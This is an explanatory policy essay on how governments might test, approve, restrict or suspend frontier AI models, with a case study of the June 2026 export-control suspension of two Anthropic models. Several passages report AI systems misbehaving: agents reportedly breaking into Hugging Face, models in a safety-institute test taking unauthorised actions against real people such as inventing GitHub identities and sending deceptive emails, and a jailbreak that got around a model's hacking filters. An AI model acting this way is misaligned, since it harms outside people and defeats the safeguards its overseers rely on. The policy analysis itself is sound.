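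But open weights also let people adapt a model to their needs and study it without the developer's permission. Outside researchers can examine how it works internally, which customers of a hosted service cannot do. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patients' records there. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large companies, which reduces the concentration of power that Howard fears. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits probably outweighed the marginal risks at the frontier, but warned that this could change with later models.

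### How far open models lag

Open models trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on Epoch's own hacking index, so it is not clear that the gap is still closing.

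The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from outside firms running the open models badly during private tests. The figures also exclude closed models that companies use internally but have not released.

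A lag of a few months still matters when models improve this fast. In February AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones.

Suppose officials keep Tern off the market because it is too good at hacking. If open developers catch up at the measured pace without any help from Tern, attackers will have an equally able model in about six months. The refusal is justified only if defenders use that time well, for example by using Tern to find flaws in hospital software and then repairing them. Keeping Tern off the market for three years would mostly deprive honest customers of it.

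The delay might last longer if open developers rely on copying. AISI measured the lag from the release dates of closed models. Developers cannot distil Tern until they have access to it, so postponing its release would also postpone the copy, though it would not hold back a developer that makes its own discoveries. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying, so outsiders cannot tell how much time a refusal would gain.

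A national rule could stop Larkfield from publishing Tern's weights, but it could not stop the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models in these comparisons, including GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi.

The American government at first left open models out of its voluntary tests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies in August 2026 that they might include open models later. The exemption made some sense while open models were less capable than the models officials had already tested. It would make much less sense for Tern if Larkfield published the weights while Tern was still the best hacking model, because attackers would get it at the same time as defenders.

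## State control of release

By September Larkfield has finished training Tern, so officials no longer need forecasts to judge it. They can read Larkfield's test results, have someone check them, run their own tests, or delay its release until they are satisfied. Suppose again that Larkfield used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train Tern and earns $2 billion a year, so the American state laws apply.

How much power any of these measures gives the state depends on what triggers it, who decides and how quickly, whether a court can overturn the decision, and what the penalties are for disobeying.

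### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires Larkfield to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on Tern when it releases the model. No official approves either document. Larkfield sets its own danger thresholds, so it would break the law mainly by ignoring its framework, misdescribing its risks or failing to report an incident. It must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

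Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Larkfield can therefore defend itself in court before it pays anything. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Larkfield earns about $5.5 million a day. If Tern brought in a tenth of that, a month's delay would cost about $16 million, so a fine alone would not be enough to make Larkfield wait.

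Illinois has followed with SB 315. Singer and colleagues count it and New York's law among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. They see the reporting duties in such laws as a way to gather evidence before legislators decide on stricter rules.

That works only if the definition of an incident covers the events that matter. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that part of the definition would not have covered the break-in. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and any unauthorised access to its weights. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives the maximum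 fine as $1 million per violation per day, so Larkfield could be fined $30 million for failing to report an incident for a month.

### Outside auditors

The FRONTIER Act would also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The very largest would need a licensed "independent verification organization" as well, to judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass the audit, but the verifier is supposed to object to the framework itself.

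A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The scheme resembles Ball's plan for private inspectors, except that the largest developers could not opt out.

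The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test even if its developer skipped a safeguard worth more than it costs. Tern, for example, carried a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion, and a $5 billion safeguard would have removed that risk. If the public stands to gain $20 billion from Tern, the benefits exceed the expected loss, and Tern could pass without the safeguard. The under secretary could prevent this by requiring developers to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

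Larkfield would choose and pay its auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October has a similar rule for evaluators. According to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Such a rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but Larkfield could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the following year. The state could prevent that by assigning the evaluators.

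Even a strict auditor has limited power without official backing. Under both bills, an outside evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

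### The review under Executive Order 14409

The federal government's own review of models before release is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets out the procedure, which for Tern would go like this:

1. Larkfield asks whether Tern is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides from classified tests of its hacking ability.
2. If Tern is covered, Larkfield may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
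3. Larkfield and officials choose "trusted partners" who will get Tern early.
4. Larkfield releases Tern to the partners, and later to everyone.

According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If the partners are to get Tern on 15 September, the government's access can start on 16 August. The order does not specify how long the partners should have Tern before the public gets it. Larkfield would face no penalty for declining the review. But if officials took 50 days, it could not appeal or use the order to sue them, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

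Officials set out the details in a framework that they completed on 1 August and showed only to selected companies. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told him that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. They must hold a submitted model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. If that description is right, the review would restrict internal use as well as release, and Larkfield's engineers could lose much of their use of Tern for a month.

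The framework reportedly left out open-weight models at first. Some of their makers thought the exclusion would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the text. The White House had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute needs such access for its tests.

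### Whether the review amounts to a licence

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the review is voluntary in name only. He points to three events. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

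Conner's organisation is on the left, but the libertarian Adam Thierer has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing or approval. But another clause preserves every power the law already gives federal departments, including their powers over exports. A company that declined the review would therefore not break any rule, though officials could still restrict its model under a different law.

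Conner's evidence is stronger for government pressure than for a licensing system. All three events happened before officials had finished the framework. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over a separate matter, so its treatment is a poor guide to how officials would treat other companies. A better test would be how officials responded if a company on good terms with the White House declined the review and released a powerful model anyway. If they took no action, the review would look voluntary.

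For Larkfield, informal pressure could be worse than a licence in some ways. A licensing law normally has published criteria, a deadline and a way to challenge decisions in court. If an official calls to ask for a delay, Larkfield has none of these, and it may not know whether its rivals got the same call. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

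### The government's testing centre

The NSA's director decides which models the review covers, and CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also has a role. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of the hardware cost of one training run of 10²⁶ operations was seven times CAISSI's annual budget.

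The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

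Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so the administration can reorganise it without changing a statute. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft in June would have put the agency into law with $100 million a year for three years. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports that the White House instead planned to move three senior CAISI officials to its own staff. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

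In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It could gain money and still lose independence. A larger budget would improve its tests, but outsiders would still need to see the results to know whether officials had acted on them.

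The arrangement may change again soon. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials he announced on 4 October, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations are therefore due at about the beginning of February 2027.

### Compulsory testing

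The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make federal testing compulsory. Larkfield would have to put Tern through a Department of Energy programme, and would pay at least $1 million a day if it released Tern without taking part. But the bill sets no passing score, so Tern would not have to pass. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their AI bill.

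Other senators are working on a bill that would allow the commerce secretary to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test its products. In a report carried by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". That definition matters more than the power to test, because it would determine which test results got Larkfield into trouble.

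Europe already has compulsory testing, though not for every release. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, or $60 million for Larkfield. But the Commission does not have to examine Tern before Larkfield sells it, and a model may be on the market for months before anything prompts an evaluation.

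Compulsory testing would also give the state's testers more responsibility for accidents. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important safety filters to see what they could do. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including inventing identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute is now building tighter network controls. A law requiring such tests would also have to set safety standards for the testers.

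It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has passed a test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Evaluators who check only whether it booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. They need to examine every step, which takes far more work.

### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, Larkfield could not release Tern until officials agreed. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, come close to such a rule. They require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. China's rules largely concern the content a service may produce, while the American proposals concern catastrophic harm.

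The usual model for approval in the American debate is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company must show through clinical trials that its product is safe and effective. Because the burden of proof is on the company, it has a strong reason to produce evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, meaning a licence that depends on required experiments, and finds that it would fit frontier AI badly in four respects if a legislature copied it unchanged.

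The first is defining the product, because Tern, unlike a pill, keeps changing after approval. Several parties may also share responsibility. A hospital might use an app that one firm built on another firm's adaptation of Tern. If the app gave dangerous advice, approval of the original model would do little to establish who should have prevented it.

Harm from an AI system can also spread, unlike liver damage from a drug, which does not pass from one patient to another. A copied model or a piece of malicious software can keep causing harm in places that the approving agency never considered.

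Uncertainty is probably the hardest problem. In a drug trial, doctors can count heart attacks among patients who took the drug and those who did not, but nobody has a complete list of what Tern might do, let alone the probability of each outcome. Even a known danger may be too rare for the tests to find. If something never happens in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about *3 ÷ n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If Tern completed 3,000 test tasks without attacking an outside system, it might still do so once in every 1,000 tasks. If ten million users each gave it one task a day, that would be 10,000 attacks a day.

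Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods before they rely on approval. Their objection is mainly about timing, because the tests may improve.

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval over several years, and five are dangerous. Suppose also that a fairly good test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

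| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 4 | 9 or 10 |
| Released | 1 | 85 or 86 |

The test reduces the share of released models that are dangerous from one in 20 to about one in 87, but about 70% of the models it holds back are safe. If only one of the 100 models had been dangerous, the test would hold back about twelve safe models for each dangerous one it stopped. A test that works well for hacking may therefore be a poor basis for refusing release when the danger is much rarer.

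Officials could give the models they held back a second, more thorough examination. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would clear all but about one of the safe models. It would also clear about one of the four dangerous ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a disaster would be and how much the safe models are worth.

Appeals matter because most of the companies waiting for approval to release a model would have a good case. A slow appeal would be nearly as bad for them as none, because their models would be out of date after a six-month wait.

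### Access in stages

Officials could approve Tern in stages, first allowing a few customers to use it, then watching what happens and widening access later. Drugs move through trials of increasing size in roughly the same way.

A trial release can find problems that tests miss. Suppose Tern has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million conversations. Three thousand tests would almost certainly miss it. But if Larkfield's first fifty customers together have 100,000 conversations with Tern each day, they will have three million in 30 days, with a 95% chance that the fault appears. Larkfield would also have to notice it, so the customers must report problems or let the company monitor their conversations.

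Customers chosen for their trustworthiness, however, will rarely try to commit fraud or build weapons, so the trial would be much better at revealing accidents than misuse. Staged access also helps against hacking by giving defenders a head start.

Under the FRONTIER Act, giving Tern to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Larkfield could therefore send Tern to a testing firm without first publishing a report. Giving it to the fifty paying customers in September would count, because they want to use it.

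Whoever chooses the first customers also has considerable power. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that in May, before Trump signed the order, some officials wanted the government to get new models first without being able to block their release. Even without that power, early access is valuable, whether to the best hacking model or to an ordinary model that does research faster than a competitor's. Conner imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one, though he does not claim that this has happened. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and afterwards the list of partners, would make such favouritism easier to detect.

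Staged release also needs a rule for when each stage ends. GPT-5.6 received approval after 12 days, but the public order sets no maximum wait. If Larkfield could expand access automatically after 60 days unless officials gave a reason against it, a limited release could not become a permanent refusal by default.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

If Tern turns out to be dangerous after release, officials may want to restrict how customers use it or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission already has a general power to do this, and two American drafts would create narrower powers.

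| Text | When officials can act | Who issues the order | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | When restriction, withdrawal or recall is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | Afterwards, if the developer challenges the decision |
| FRONTIER Act | On a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | Afterwards, in the federal court in Washington |
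| Anthropic's October draft | When a foreseeable danger is close at hand and could cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before any order |

The Commission's power is the broadest, and the AI Act sets no fixed expiry date for its orders. Before issuing an order, the Commission can discuss the problem with Larkfield and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. If Larkfield ignored an order, the Commission could impose the same fine as for refusing an evaluation. An order would cover only the EU market, so Larkfield could keep selling Tern in the United States.

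Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a first order on a preliminary finding, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. Larkfield could then demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, almost twice what Larkfield earns, and wilful disobedience would be a crime.

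The two orders together would last 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is close to AISI's lower estimate of how long open models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. The delay would give defenders some time, but the case for a renewal would weaken as attackers got other models that were nearly as good.

Anthropic's draft bill requires the most before officials can stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a judge would probably know little about AI and would depend on evidence from the government's testers, whose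 centre has a budget of $10 million.

Requiring the danger to be near could exclude some of the most serious cases. Suppose Tern could help a novice make a virus, but the work would take a year. Anthropic's lawyers might argue that harm a year away is not a near-term risk. By the time the harm was near, the novice would already have everything he needed from Tern. The FRONTIER Act may be more flexible, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A court could find that the risk was present as soon as Tern was available, even if the attack was a year away. Amodei's November plan would drop the imminence requirement.

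Both American drafts are written to keep officials from bypassing the procedure. The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address part of Conner's complaint, though an official could still cite a different reason for the restriction.

The drafts would also replace some state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The act targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal duties. Larkfield would have a single set of rules to follow, while the public would gain audits and a federal power to stop a model. But if the Commerce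 Department enforced the rules weakly, states would have less freedom to respond with stricter ones.

None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text is only an early private draft. Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers, which suggests he would not sign new rules.

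Even a strong suspension power would come too late if Larkfield published Tern's weights in December. The FRONTIER Act would count publishing the weights as a substantial modification if doing so called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and Larkfield would then have to publish a report on the results. But Larkfield could publish the report on the same day as the weights, which would leave officials no time to read it before the first downloads.

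## Control by emergency order: the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market without any law written for that purpose. It used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. People have since cited the episode both as evidence that the state can act fast when it must and as evidence that officials who act without published criteria act arbitrarily.

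### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat but giving no details. A letter from the Commerce Department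 arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction applied "until further notice" and covered citizens of allied countries, many foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff.

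Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei told Lutnick by phone that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

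### Why the government acted

The administration's main public explanation was the jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

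Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it had shown the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

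Britain's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that sounds more serious. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes an institute researcher, who said his team produced it within hours and, after two more days of work, sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Nobody has established whether this influenced the order.

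A second explanation is that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, as a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds that officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, over access for a foreign organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had already cut off that customer, a global telecoms firm, without needing a threat. Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Still, foreign access would explain the choice of export controls better than the jailbreak would, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as easily.

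Critics suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over access to its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order on social media. Quartz reports that the NSA had sought exceptions to use Mythos in its own hacking operations. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the June order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

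WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, later found the Pentagon's measures against the company unlawful. Her ruling makes retaliation by another department more plausible, but it did not concern the export order. The end of the June dispute is some evidence against retaliation. Officials lifted the order after technical changes, and the commitments Anthropic published at the time concern testing, information-sharing and research, not weapons or surveillance. Different officials may also have had different motives.

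### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. He relied on two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second power does not seem to justify cutting off users such as a hospital in Britain.

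The order also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If Larkfield gives Tern's weights to a French engineer in its Texas office, the law can treat this as an export to France, even though nothing has left Texas. (The rule does not apply if she is a permanent US resident.) But Fable 5's customers never received its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

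| Thing controlled | Argument for calling it an export | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They are the technology itself | Only some of the developer's foreign staff would be affected |
| Dangerous answers | They may contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as attack software | Most answers contain nothing of the kind |
| Any use of the running model | Foreigners could get around the filters, or copy the model's abilities | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

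The order depended on the broadest of these readings, because it barred foreigners from using the models for anything. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

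Commerce could reply that foreign companies can distil a model, so access eventually gives them the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover giving a foreigner that version. The comparison would be weaker if distilling a model were much easier than reconstructing a program.

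The government has an arguable case. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of technology they exist to govern. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, also found the legal basis plausible.

### Other powers already in law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block many dealings with foreigners. The Treasury already uses it to stop some cloud services from reaching Russia, so the Act suits remote access better than the export rules do. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the Act, and a model's answers may well count as such materials.

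The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report large training runs. The Act would suit an order to give the military first use of Mythos 5, but it would be much harder to use as authority for switching the model off for everyone.

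### What a court could have decided

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This should help a company that denies that access is an export, but the help may be limited because *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law's provisions on judicial review. A challenger would therefore probably have to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

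The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes their property. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its American wind farms on security grounds. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic says that when it received the order, the government had given it only verbal evidence. The government could reply that nobody has a right to export, and that in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. Anthropic did get weeks of technical meetings, but the officials it met with were also the ones who decided.

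The First Amendment question is more open, because no court has settled whether model weights or a model's answers are protected speech. In 1990s lawsuits over encryption software, the digital-rights group EFF helped establish that computer code can be protected. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code does. Model weights are a harder case, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them. A model's answers look more like speech, and people have a right to receive information.

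A retaliation claim would avoid this problem, because officials cannot constitutionally restrict a company's model to punish the company for its opinions, whether or not the model is speech.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit ended without a ruling on the order. A future order could also easily go without a ruling, because a company that needs officials' permission to sell its best product will usually negotiate before it sues.

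### How fast the government acted

Both models were offline about a day after Amazon's warning and within five hours of the letter, whereas an ordinary new regulation takes months. The state can therefore act quickly, at least when a company hosts its own model and obeys.

Undoing the order took 18 days. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

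It is much less clear whether the government had to act at all. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to repeat what Amazon had done could have used GPT-5.5 the next morning. But officials did not know this on Thursday night. They had a warning from a credible company about a model whose maker had called an earlier version too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition.

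A halt of two or three days to check Amazon's report would have been easy to defend, but keeping the order in place for another two weeks needed better evidence. The British result might have provided some if the institute was close to finding a jailbreak that worked for almost any hacking task. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found such a jailbreak.

### Whether the order was arbitrary

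On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation steps legally required before controlling an emerging technology. A published procedure would have answered many of these questions in advance.

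One official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This rough criterion partly answers Anthropic's objection that weaker models could do the same things. Officials may have worried less about what Amazon had extracted from Fable 5 than about what a better jailbreak could extract from the stronger underlying model. But other developers could not have known where the bar was or how strong their filters had to be.

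Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that no other department had to approve it, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the officially voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409. Larkfield would learn from this to consult officials before releasing Tern, but not what it would have to prove to them.

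Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such decisions can become a rule before anyone has proposed one. Defenders of discretion can reply that officials cannot write criteria for dangers nobody has foreseen, and that detailed criteria might help attackers. Those are good reasons to keep some tests secret, but not to hide who decides, how long an order lasts or how a company can contest it. The secrecy kept outsiders from telling whether Lutnick made a sound decision or acted on a grudge, though it does not prove that he was wrong.

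### What a statutory process would have required

On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier, with outside assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism. Applied to the June case, the four principles would have required roughly the following:

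| Principle | What happened | What the principle would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | A private letter without reasons | A written finding, public except for its classified parts |
| Fair | A 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's account, and no similar order for other models | A chance to answer the evidence, and the same test for comparable models |
| Clear | No end date and no published standard for a repair | A known threshold, an expiry date and conditions for lifting the order |
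| Grounded in technical facts | Verbal evidence, which Anthropic disputed | An independent comparison with what other models could already do |

Such a process does not have to be slow. A 45-day first order under the FRONTIER Act would have been more than enough for this dispute. Anthropic's October draft is stricter and would probably not have allowed the suspension based on Amazon's report alone. Legislators could reasonably set a lower bar for a pause of a few days than for a long ban.

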